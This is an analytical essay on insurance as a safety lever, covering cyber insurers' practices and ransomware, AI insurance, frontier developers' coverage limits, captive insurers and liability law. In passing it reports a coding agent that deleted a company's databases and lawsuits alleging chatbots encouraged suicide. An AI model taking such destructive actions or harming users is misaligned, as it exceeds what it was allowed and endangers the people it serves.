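Cyber insurers have been trying to influence their customers for much longer than AI insurers have. They ask about a firm's defences before selling it a policy, can warn it about new threats during the year, and help choose who responds to an attack. Two studies by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describe how insurers used these opportunities before and after ransomware made cover scarce.

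*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) drew on 53 interviews from July 2020 to January 2021. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) drew on 65 from September 2021 to February 2022. Most interviewees in the first study and nearly half in the second worked in the insurance industry. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise and asked them to suggest others. The studies are therefore good evidence of how insurers work, but they can't measure how many firms became safer.

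### A truthful yes

An insurer usually starts with a questionnaire. A common question is whether the firm uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A director at a brokerage told MacColl and colleagues that the honest answer is often "yes, but". For example, the firm might use MFA only on the private connection that staff use from home, and not on the systems they reach through it.

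Suppose a firm has 400 accounts and has turned on MFA for 380 of them. It can answer yes when an insurer's form asks whether it uses MFA. If a criminal then buys 50 of the firm's passwords, drawn at random from its accounts, the chance that at least one of them opens an account without MFA is about 94 percent. The chance would be 12.5 percent if only one account lacked MFA, but the firm would give the same answer on the form. Insurers would learn more by asking which accounts can still be opened with only a password.

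Schwarcz and Wolff make the same criticism of questions about encryption, which also leave out how the firm has set it up. An insurer can't easily check the answers, because it has no access to the firm's internal systems and few underwriters have the technical training to know what to look for.

Small firms get the lightest checks. In 2020 an insurer might ask a small business as few as four questions, while the underwriters of a FTSE 100 company would visit its sites, interview its staff and examine its hardware. This is mostly because of cost. If a policy brings in $1,600 and the insurer expects to pay half of that in claims, paying a consultant for one day could use up the rest.

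An insurer can still check the answers after a claim. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to void the policy of a customer that had suffered a ransomware attack, because the customer had misrepresented its use of MFA. The two sides agreed to void it. The risk of losing cover gives firms a reason to answer carefully, but a manager who sincerely but wrongly answered yes would learn about the gap only after an attack. Insurers have also been reluctant to decline claims. Several told MacColl and colleagues in 2020 that competition made it hard to do so even when the customer had been negligent.

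### Scans from outside

Many insurers also scan the parts of a customer's network that face the internet, much as criminals do. Insurers often check for Remote Desktop, a Windows feature that lets staff control an office computer from elsewhere. If a firm leaves it open to the whole internet, anyone with a stolen password can try to log in. One underwriter in the 2023 study said their company declined any applicant that had left Remote Desktop exposed, then offered terms once the applicant had closed it and the insurer had checked.

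A scan costs little, so an insurer can repeat it during the year for all its customers. When a serious flaw in Microsoft's email servers became public in 2021, one insurer scanned its customers and found 750 that had it. Its staff phoned and emailed them, and within a couple of weeks only five or six still had the flaw. Many of the 750 would probably have fixed it anyway, since it was in the news, but some small firms might not have known that it affected them.

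The American insurer Corvus claimed a larger effect, a 65 percent fall in ransomware claims between April and September 2020, which it credited to its scans. MacColl and colleagues treat this as a tangible benefit, but the figure comes from Corvus itself, and its strength as evidence depends on the number of claims. A fall from 20 claims to 7 would probably not be luck, but a fall from 6 to 2 easily could be. Ransomware losses were rising across the market that year, which makes Corvus's claim more plausible.

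Scans can't see behind a firm's outer defences, so they miss things like whether staff can spot a fraudulent email and whether the backups work. They also raise false alarms. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 10,000 customers have a certain flaw, and the scan catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. It will flag 180 firms correctly and 294 incorrectly. More than half of the firms that get a warning won't have the flaw, and some of those will probably ignore the next warning.

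### Discounts and free services

Discounts have been a weak tool for improving security, partly because insurers didn't know how much each control was worth. Romanosky and colleagues found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas insurers filed with American regulators took no account of security, according to MacColl and colleagues. In Britain, a representative of an insurance industry body asked insurers whether they would charge less to a firm with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security. They said it was nice to have but probably wouldn't affect the price.

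Some discounts did exist. One insurer reduced the deductible for small firms if 80 percent of their staff completed an online course. In a 2020 article that the 2021 study cites, Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore distinguish between rewarding firms for controls they already have and paying them to add new ones. They found that insurers did only the first. The distinction matters less if the reward is public, because a firm without the control can add it and get the lower price at its next renewal. But most discounts depended on an underwriter's private judgement, so firms couldn't plan for them.

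Insurers also offer services meant to prevent attacks, such as staff training, password managers and access to a part-time security chief, but customers haven't used them much. In a 2020 industry survey, 28 percent of respondents had used such services, and only 48 percent of those (about 13 percent of all respondents) said the services met their needs. The services may still help the few small firms that use them, since small firms are the least likely to have their own security staff.

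### Who answers the phone after an attack

Customers praise help after an attack more than any other part of cyber insurance. Insurers keep a panel of approved law firms, forensic investigators, negotiators and public relations advisers, whom a victim can reach through a hotline. A small firm would struggle to find these people during a crisis. Large firms often have their own under contract, and interviewees from large firms told MacColl and colleagues that they would probably use those instead. But even among insured British businesses, a 2020 government survey found that 54 percent had no cover for incident response and 73 percent had none for forensic analysis.

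A good response reduces the damage from an attack but does not stop it. The response could also help prevent later attacks if investigators told the insurer how the attackers got in. For example, if most attackers entered through accounts that the insurer's MFA question overlooked, the insurer could change the question. But lawyers' efforts to keep the findings privileged often prevent insurers from learning how attackers got in.

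In 2018 the legal scholar Shauhin Talesh described cyber insurers as "compliance managers" for businesses, and MacColl and colleagues draw on this description when they discuss the expertise insurers pass on to customers. Schwarcz and Wolff are more critical, arguing that insurers mainly help customers limit their legal liability by bringing in lawyers early, and do little to change the controls that would have stopped the attack. Both descriptions fit, because an insurer's panel of approved outside firms may restore a small firm's systems within days while also preventing any written record of why they failed.

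### When cover became scarce

For most of its history, cyber insurance was a soft market, in which many insurers compete for business, prices are low and terms are generous. An underwriter who asked for stronger security could lose the customer to a rival that asked for less. One interviewee in the 2021 study said cyber insurance had become so cheap and broad that there was "neither carrot nor stick". Insurers might have agreed on minimum standards, but some feared that competition regulators would object.

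The ransomware losses led to a hard market, in which cover is expensive and scarce. Readers can use the two studies to compare insurers' practices within about a year.

| Practice | Interviews in 2020–21 | Interviews in 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for small firms | Sometimes only four | An extra ransomware form for firms of every size that want ransomware cover |
| MFA and off-site backups | Seldom a condition of cover | A condition of ransomware cover for nearly all firms except the smallest |
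| Flaws found by scans | Unclear whether the customer had to fix them | Some insurers refused to offer terms until the customer did |
| Firms with weak security | Insurers competed to cover them | Insurers turned some away or gave them much lower limits |

Insurers also began to enforce conditions over time. Some sold policies on the condition that the firm turn on MFA within 30 or 60 days. Chubb added a clause under which a customer that leaves a known software flaw unfixed bears a growing share of any loss the flaw causes. Brokers, who earn commission only if a sale goes through, started checking clients against insurers' common requirements before applying for coverage. One underwriter described firms that failed to meet the requirements, put the controls in place, and came back two or three months later to buy a policy.

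The best case for insurers' influence is that they refuse cover to firms that lack certain controls, and this approach has a sound economic basis. An insurer can refuse cover knowing only that a control is worth having, whereas setting a discount requires knowing how much the control reduces losses, which can take thousands of policy-years to learn. Refusal can also persuade a firm that a small discount would not, such as one that needs the policy to keep a large customer.

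It is less clear that insurers chose the right controls. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that ten key measures would stop 80 to 90 percent of ransomware. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers have good evidence about which measures work best, and a security practitioner writes in *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that insurers generally have little idea what leads to serious incidents. The sceptics are probably right to doubt precise percentages. But insurers didn't need claims data to know that criminals log in with stolen passwords or that a firm with good backups can restore its files. Backups are only a partial remedy, since many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it.

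Accounts of how much insurers achieved are often imprecise. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, writes that MFA became an industry mainstay because insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s. The interviews suggest this happened around 2021, and insurers weren't the only cause. The attacks also frightened managers, and software companies and governments were recommending MFA too. An insurance executive in the 2023 study said that refusing cover had "driven much broader adoption of MFA". The executive had seen the applications, but the account doesn't compare applicants with firms that never applied.

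### Whether the demands lasted

The interviews for the 2023 study ended in February 2022, before prices began to fall, so they don't cover what happened next. Several insurers had already told MacColl and colleagues that they would rather keep clients and build market share than make claims payments depend on security controls. As cover becomes cheap again, more insurers will face that choice.

The American figures in the earlier table give another rough check on whether firms kept up their defences. Claims came to between $760 and $950 per policy in 2022 and about $790 in 2024, while the average premium fell. If insurers had dropped their security requirements and firms had promptly switched off their defences, claims per policy would probably have risen. The loss ratio rose in 2025, but an 8 percent fall in prices with unchanged claims would have been enough to cause that. The figures are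 consistent with insurers keeping their standards, but also with criminals finding other targets or customers buying less cover.

Some controls should stay in place after the pressure to adopt them eases. Once a firm has set up MFA and its staff are used to it, keeping it takes little effort, and turning it off would take a deliberate decision. Fixing software flaws promptly, however, takes work every week. A softer insurance market is therefore more likely to make firms lax about maintenance than to make them drop MFA.

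The change may also be hard to see by comparing application forms from 2022 and 2026. An insurer under pressure can keep all its questions but become readier to accept a qualified yes, because asking a question costs it almost nothing, whereas refusing a customer costs it the whole premium.

### Whether insured firms were safer to begin with

If insured firms suffer fewer attacks than uninsured ones, insurers may have made them more secure, or may only have selected firms that already were. Suppose 500 firms have MFA and a 1 percent chance of an incident each year, and another 500 lack it and have a 3 percent chance. Together, the 1,000 firms can expect 20 incidents a year. An insurer then announces that it will cover only firms with MFA.

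If every firm without MFA declines the policy, the insured firms have a 1 percent incident rate and the uninsured 3 percent, but there are still 20 incidents. If 200 of those firms instead install MFA to get the policy, and their risk falls to 1 percent, the total falls to 16. The insured and uninsured rates are the same in both cases, even though the insurer prevented four incidents in the second and none in the first.

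Firms that buy cyber insurance may be more or less secure than other firms to begin with. Large British organisations buy it more often than small ones, and they tend to have better defences but also attract more ambitious criminals. Banks may owe little of their security to insurers. An interviewee at one financial company told MacColl and colleagues that insurance would never change its security practices. But adverse selection draws in firms with weaker defences, at least when nobody checks applicants' security.

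Some cyber insurers have tens of thousands of small customers, so they could find out more with an experiment. An insurer could send its usual warnings about urgent flaws to all of them, then phone a random half and help them with the repair. By the earlier calculation, one year of data on about 2,300 firms in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop in the annual incident rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. The experiment would measure the effect of the help, but not of requirements such as MFA, which an insurer might not want to waive for a random half of its applicants.

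### Paying the ransom

Insurers may also have made the problem worse. In 2021 a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said insurers were funding organised crime by covering ransoms. Critics argue that insurers would rather pay a ransom than pay for a longer and costlier recovery, that cover lets small firms pay ransoms they could not otherwise afford, and that criminals look for insured victims because those victims can pay more.

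A policy's terms determine how it affects the victim's choice. Suppose a firm can refuse to pay and lose $900,000 in income and recovery costs, or pay a $500,000 ransom and still lose $200,000. The policies below all have a $100,000 deductible.

| Firm's insurance | Cost to the firm if it refuses | Cost to the firm if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| Covers ransom and recovery in full | $100,000 | $100,000 |
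| Covers ransom in full, but at most $300,000 for recovery | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Covers recovery in full, but at most $100,000 of ransom | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The uninsured firm saves $200,000 by paying the ransom, if it can find the money. A fully insured firm has no financial reason to prefer paying or refusing. A low cap on cover for recovery costs makes paying far more attractive, while a low cap on cover for ransoms makes it far less so. An insurer that wanted firms to pay fewer ransoms could therefore write a policy that covers downtime generously and ransoms hardly at all.

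Nearly everyone who spoke to MacColl and colleagues for the 2023 study, including incident responders who thought the industry had fuelled ransomware, said that insurers don't tell victims whether to pay. The best-known counterexample is the 2019 attack on Lake City, Florida. A city spokesperson said the insurer had made the decision, but a person directly involved told the researchers that the advice came from an outside lawyer and the spokesperson had confused the two. The lawyer may well have come from an insurer's panel, though, and many interviewees had a commercial reason to defend insurers. The study concludes that there is no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay. But interviews are a poor way to measure a difference in payment rates, so a moderate one could easily exist.

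Under many policies, victims must get the insurer's consent before paying a ransom if they want to be reimbursed, and insurers say they give it only as a last resort. But one American broker had never seen an insurer refuse once the customer had decided to pay. Policies seldom define "last resort". At least one firm that negotiates with the criminals takes a percentage of the ransom, which gives it little reason to argue against paying.

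Insurance can also help a victim avoid paying a ransom. Cover for lost income gives the victim more time, and a recovery specialist said that delaying the decision by even a few days made payment less likely. Panel firms know which gangs supply working decryption keys and can sometimes restore files without one. Coveware, which responds to ransomware attacks, reported that 41 percent of its clients paid in 2022, down from 76 percent in 2019. Insurers may deserve some credit for this, but better backups and police action probably helped too. Insurers are barred from reimbursing payments to gangs under sanctions, but they tend to treat a gang that nobody can identify as unsanctioned.

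The claim that criminals seek out insured firms is the weakest. One gang member did call them "one of the tastiest morsels", but most gangs break in wherever they can. People who sell access to hacked networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue, and only one of the listings examined in one study mentioned insurance. Criminals do use a policy once they are inside. The Conti gang instructed its members, in a manual that was leaked, to search for files containing words such as "insurance" and "underwriting", and a study of more than 700 ransom negotiations found that a stolen policy severely weakens the victim's position. Even so, the victim's revenue seems to be the biggest factor in the size of the demand. Firms can reduce the risk cheaply by storing the policy off their network.

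Ransoms fund further attacks, mostly on other firms. In a 2023 government survey, only 30 percent of British businesses had any cyber cover, and 7 percent had a dedicated policy. An insurer with a small share of that market bears little of the loss from those further attacks, so it has little reason to insist that clients refuse to pay. The 2021 study urged the British government to review whether to ban ransom payments. The 2023 study opposed an outright ban, but wanted insurers to require victims to show in writing that they had tried the alternatives and to notify the authorities before paying.

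### What would have to differ for AI

The AI version of the MFA question might be whether a person approves an agent's actions. A firm could truthfully say yes even if one clerk approved 400 payments in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds each, or if staff reviewed only payments above $10,000. The insurer would need to know which actions the agent can take without approval and how often reviewers reject an action.

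CSIS notes that cyber insurance grew for about twenty years without a way to verify that customers had the safeguards they claimed, and insurers have the same difficulty with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers have the staff to examine AI systems. Outside auditors, like those who check firms against AIUC-1, could supply the expertise. An article for the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurer, discusses whether these audits will turn into box-ticking. That risk is greater if the customer chooses the auditor and can switch to another after a bad report. An insurer can avoid this problem by choosing the auditor itself.

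An insurer can test a public chatbot from outside, much as cyber insurers scan for open ports, but that won't reveal whether an agent has a key to the customer's databases. The company that supplies the model may know more, because it has records of what the agent was asked to do and which tools it tried to use. The partnerships with model providers that Trout and colleagues propose could therefore give AI insurers better information than cyber insurers had. But customers may not want an insurer to see those records, and a provider whose model was at fault has a reason to share them selectively.

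An annual check is also too slow for AI. A firm can change the model behind its agent, or give the agent new permissions, in an afternoon. The safeguards that an underwriter approved in January might not suit the system that causes a loss in June. The insurer could ask for new tests after each major change, with a grace period to complete them. It could also borrow Chubb's approach to neglected software and make customers bear more of any loss if they keep using a model that its developer has withdrawn for safety reasons. Insurers and customers would have to agree on what counts as a major change, which is harder than checking whether someone has installed a patch.

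Trout and colleagues cite two surveys. In one, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a firm can manage a risk adequately without a mature system. But cyber underwriters were similarly relaxed before ransomware.

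Some controls from cyber insurance carry over to AI with little change. Backups that an agent cannot reach would have greatly reduced the damage at PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the company's databases. An insurer can check that backups are out of reach by trying to delete a test copy with the agent's key. Spending limits enforced by the bank are just as easy to verify. Neither control depends on how capable the model is or how often its developer updates it, so both make better conditions of cover than a general promise to supervise the AI. Cyber insurers could not insist on MFA and backups until large losses had made cover scarce. AI insurers have not had such losses, and a customer that dislikes their conditions may still have silent cover under an older policy.

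## How much of a frontier developer's risk insurers will cover

Cyber insurers had the most influence over their customers when cover was scarce. Cover is even scarcer for frontier developers, but they are far richer than the firms cyber insurers turned away and may need it less.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to National Law Review. It called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might not find some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, or at all. It added that its existing policies might not be enough if people misused its models, if the models behaved badly, or if customers deployed them in high-risk settings.

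Anthropic also said that wars and natural disasters could cost it more in lost business than its insurance would pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company depends on chips made in Taiwan. If fighting there cut off its supply, insurers would probably cite a war exclusion.

Anthropic also states in the filing, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient". A developer's contracts can limit what it owes its customers but do not bind strangers harmed by its model, so insurance matters most for those strangers' claims.

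Risk warnings in an IPO filing are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said companies commonly list a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Adding one more does a company little harm, while leaving out one that mattered may lead to a shareholder lawsuit. The warning about insurance is more credible because insurers and brokers say much the same. But investors cannot tell from it how much cover Anthropic has.

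### What developers can buy

The best public figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, with help from Aon, had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower, according to Insurance Journal, but everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses.

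A company usually builds up a limit this large in layers, with each insurer agreeing to pay part of the loss. If no insurer will risk more than $25 million on one developer, a $300 million limit takes twelve insurers and a $2 billion limit takes eighty. Specialist AI insurers cannot fill much of the gap, since the largest limits that Armilla, Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company advertise add up to only $125 million.

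Insurers might not pay the whole $300 million for one disaster. Trout points out that policies usually limit the payout per claim to far less than the yearly total, and that an insurer may count many lawsuits over one mistake as a single claim. He is also almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions would rule out coverage for several of the disasters people fear most from advanced AI.

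Newer AI policies can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a model named in the policy and used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic says in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". An insurer could cite that statement against the company in a dispute.

Insurance sellers agree that developers can't buy enough cover. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers broadly lacked the capacity to cover model providers. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, said there was too little capacity for every kind of risk from the AI boom, though this was changing. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to a Wall Street Journal report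 in Hindustan Times. Lewin-Smith sells AI cover and benefits if it seems scarce, but OpenAI's modest limit supports his claim.

The most that insurers will cover for one developer seems to be about $500 million. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kalinich estimated that insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million or $500 million. Trout reached a similar figure after talking with insurers. He thinks a few large insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover at a steep price, but he expects supply to fail much above $500 million.

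American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital beyond what they expect to owe. That money also has to support their other policies, but they could afford to sell more cover, and they already sell airlines and nuclear operators cover in the low billions. Airlines have decades of crash records and nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect the plants, but no insurer has comparable knowledge of frontier AI. Trout and colleagues think coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

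### The claims so far

The table sets these limits beside the sums that people have already claimed or expect to claim from AI companies.

| Claim or limit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric's claim against Google | More than $110 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Loss from one company that Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb | $400–500 million |
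| Anthropic's copyright settlement, 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Liabilities that the biggest AI companies are building up, according to specialist AI insurers | Tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars |

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says Google's AI search summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it. It blames the error for $25 million of lost sales in 2024. A policy the size of OpenAI's could pay a claim like this in full, if it covered defamation.

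Anthropic's settlement with authors whose books it had used was five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit. EconoFact calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was using some of its own funds to cover potential settlements. But copyright cases are a poor guide to what insurers might cover in the future. The developers chose to collect the material, so the loss was hardly accidental, and insurers rarely cover a lawsuit that began before the customer applied.

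Injury claims are closer to what liability insurers normally cover. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that many insurers don't know they could be exposed to such cases. Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but a Moody's report cited by the Wall Street Journal says it may protect AI companies less because they contribute to the content themselves.

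The estimate of tens or hundreds of billions is the least reliable figure in the table because it comes from people who sell AI insurance and depends on claims that courts may reject.

### Whether the developers could pay

A rich developer can pay most claims without insurance. The economic case for insuring one depends partly on it being judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it might do. Trout tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. He chose $20 billion because he thinks no company has more commercial cover, even across several policies.

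In 2025 he found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay. He thought the smaller developers probably could not, because they were losing money and their main assets were software and staff, which creditors would struggle to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI were uncertain cases because they might survive by raising more money, unless the disaster scared investors away.

Their finances have changed greatly since then. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). A private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia was due to raise another $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A $20 billion liability would use up about a fifth of the combined proceeds. By Trout's test, Anthropic is no longer judgment-proof,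 at least while it holds the cash.

However, Anthropic plans to spend that cash. It expects to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceX payments alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month, which would exhaust the new money in under three years if Anthropic had no other income. NDTV Profit notes that many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. A disaster that drove customers away would therefore reduce Anthropic's income but leave many of its costs unchanged.

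Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Suppose a developer went bankrupt with $60 billion in assets, owing $120 billion to suppliers and lenders and $40 billion to victims. If all creditors were paid the same percentage of what they were owed, the victims would receive 37.5 percent, or $15 billion. They would receive less if lenders had first claim on some of the assets.

The developer could raise money by issuing new shares. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, so $20 billion would be less than 2 percent of the company's value. But the share price depends on future profits, and a disaster that created a huge liability might also lead governments to shut down the company's best models.

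A large enough disaster would exceed even these resources. Suppose a developer has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $3 trillion of harm, for which it would be fully liable. A precaution that halves the chance prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm a year. If bankruptcy would cost the owners only $100 billion in cash, the precaution is worth $50 million a year to them. If they would also lose the rest of a $1.3 trillion market value, it is worth $650 million a year to them, still less than half the expected harm it prevents. A $2 billion insurance policy would change little, because it would raise what victims could collect from $100 billion to $102 billion.

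Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. This is only an intuition, but the developers' new finances strengthen it for claims of that size. They don't strengthen it for a $3 trillion disaster, for which every developer is judgment-proof.

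### Why a rich company may insure itself

OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and has discussed forming a captive insurer. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the Financial Times report, says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for liabilities from cyber incidents and social media.

A captive moves money within a group of companies without reducing the group's risk. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and the captive pays a $200 million claim, the two together are $200 million poorer, just as they would have been without insurance. A captive does keep some money separate from the budget for chips, and it can provide a certificate of insurance for customers who ask for one.

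Price is a strong reason to prefer a captive. If an outside insurer charges 10 percent of the limit, ten years of premiums equal the whole limit. A company that expects a full loss less often than once in ten years will, on average, save money by keeping the risk, and a company with $100 billion in cash can easily bear a $500 million loss. Trout adds that a captive files fewer forms with regulators, can cover risks that other insurers exclude, and can buy reinsurance directly. The developer also reveals less about itself, which matters to a company that guards its models and test results.

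The same features leave a captive with little power to make its parent safer. Its managers work for the company whose risk they must judge. If they raised the premium because a model seemed dangerous, the extra money would stay in the group, and they could hardly refuse to cover their only customer. An ordinary insurer needs a good financial rating to attract business, so rating agencies can discourage it from underpricing a risk. A captive can usually ignore a downgrade if its parent doesn't mind. Regulators still require it to hold a minimum amount of capital.

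A captive that buys reinsurance brings back some outside scrutiny, because the reinsurer has its own money at stake. Rich companies buy outside protection when they can get it on good terms. Trout notes that Google's parent, Alphabet, used catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover. But no catastrophe bonds cover failures of AI models.

### What the cover would cost

The insurers Trout spoke to suggested pricing catastrophic cover at roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and technology errors and omissions insurance costs 0.3 to 3 percent. A $500 million limit at 10 percent would cost $50 million a year, compared with at most $2.5 million at the usual cyber rates.

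Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had grown to an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, based on the latest month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The table compares premiums with that annual rate. The $2 billion row is hypothetical, since insurers probably would not sell that much.

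| Policy limit | Premium at 6% | Premium at 10% | Share of revenue at 10% | Time to earn the 10% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $18 million | $30 million | 0.04% | 3 hours |
| $500 million | $30 million | $50 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| $2 billion | $120 million | $200 million | 0.25% | 22 hours |

OpenAI's reported revenue is lower, at $50 billion a year, but the $200 million premium would still be only 0.4 percent of it. The premium would be a larger share of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the premium would be about 6 percent of the annual total. Managers would notice the expense, but in the third quarter Anthropic spent about as much on computing every four days.

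Insurance would probably give a frontier developer little financial reason to take more care, because doing so would lower the premium very little. An insurer that sells a $500 million policy for $50 million needs another $450 million to pay a claim for the full limit. If it sets all of this aside and investors want a 10 percent return, as in the earlier example, the capital costs $45 million a year. That leaves $5 million of the premium for claims, enough to cover a 1 percent annual chance of paying the full limit. If the developer halved that chance, the insurer would save $2.5 million a year in expected claims. An insurer that could spread the risk across its other business would need less capital and might charge less, but the saving in expected claims would be the same.

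By comparison, suppose the precaution is an extra week of testing before the developer releases a model that would raise its revenue by 5 percent. At annual revenue of $81 billion, the delay costs about $78 million. The insurer could justify a discount that large only if the policy limit were about $16 billion, more than thirty times what insurers seem willing to sell to one developer. The exact figures are invented, but the discount an insurer could offer would still be far too small if the delay cost a tenth as much.

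The same premium could matter much more to a smaller company. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had revenue of about $100 million a year in 2025, and a $50 million premium would have taken about half of it. A discount of a few million dollars could then pay for real precautions. But smaller developers mostly don't build the most capable models.

A large developer might still change its conduct to get a policy it wanted for another reason. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and will lose money if its judgement is wrong. A captive can't offer this reassurance. If investors or large customers insisted on outside cover, an insurer could ask for safeguards in return, though the developer might look for a less demanding insurer.

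Directors and officers insurance pays when someone sues a company's managers personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that if staff reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny this cover. The risk to their own savings might influence executives more than a premium the company earns back in a few hours, but it could also make them prefer that nobody put safety problems in writing, as lawyers already do after cyber attacks.

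## Whether insurers could regulate frontier developers

A frontier developer that earns back its premium in a few hours has little reason to care about a discount. People who hope that insurers will make these companies safer therefore expect them to do more than set prices. Insurers would also demand safeguards, inspect what developers do, pay for safety research and turn away companies that take too many risks. For this to reduce harm, six things have to be true:

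1. Developers are liable for the harms they cause.
2. They buy real insurance against those harms.
3. Insurers can tell safer developers from less safe ones.
4. Competition lets insurers act on what they know.
5. Developers change their conduct in response.
6. The harms that matter most fall within the cover.

Each condition can be partly met, but if one fails completely, the others can't make up for it. Even an insurer that understands a developer perfectly can't regulate it if courts won't hold the developer liable or if the policy excludes the disaster.

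Schwarcz and Wolff use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers won't be able to tell safer AI companies from less safe ones, and that competition would stop them from acting on the difference even if they could. They conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to bring significant changes in how companies audit, test and protect their systems. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can reduce harm even when they price risk badly. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain if governments took his advice, though he says that he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it. He expects insurers to achieve little with frontier developers unless governments intervene, so he disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less about the present market than about how much better rules could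 improve it.

### Liability before insurance

As Weil and Arnold point out, a company has no reason to insure against harms it doesn't expect to pay for. Requiring insurance would not solve this, because premiums would not reflect the risk of harm. Suppose a state required every developer to carry $1 billion of cover but protected any developer that published a safety report from lawsuits. Insurers would expect almost no claims, so they would charge a careless developer about as little as a careful one and have no reason to inspect either.

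Lawmakers have recently moved away from liability. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused. The law he signed a year later relies on reporting, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Riedenstein reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. Victims can still sue for negligence, as seven families did in November 2025 over chatbots that they say induced psychosis or encouraged suicide. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) calls these cases some of the earliest tests of the law.

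Negligence can be very hard to prove when nobody can say why a model gave a particular answer. Many scholars therefore favour strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for companies that sell AI. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because many victims already have health insurance for the same injuries and customers would pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices.

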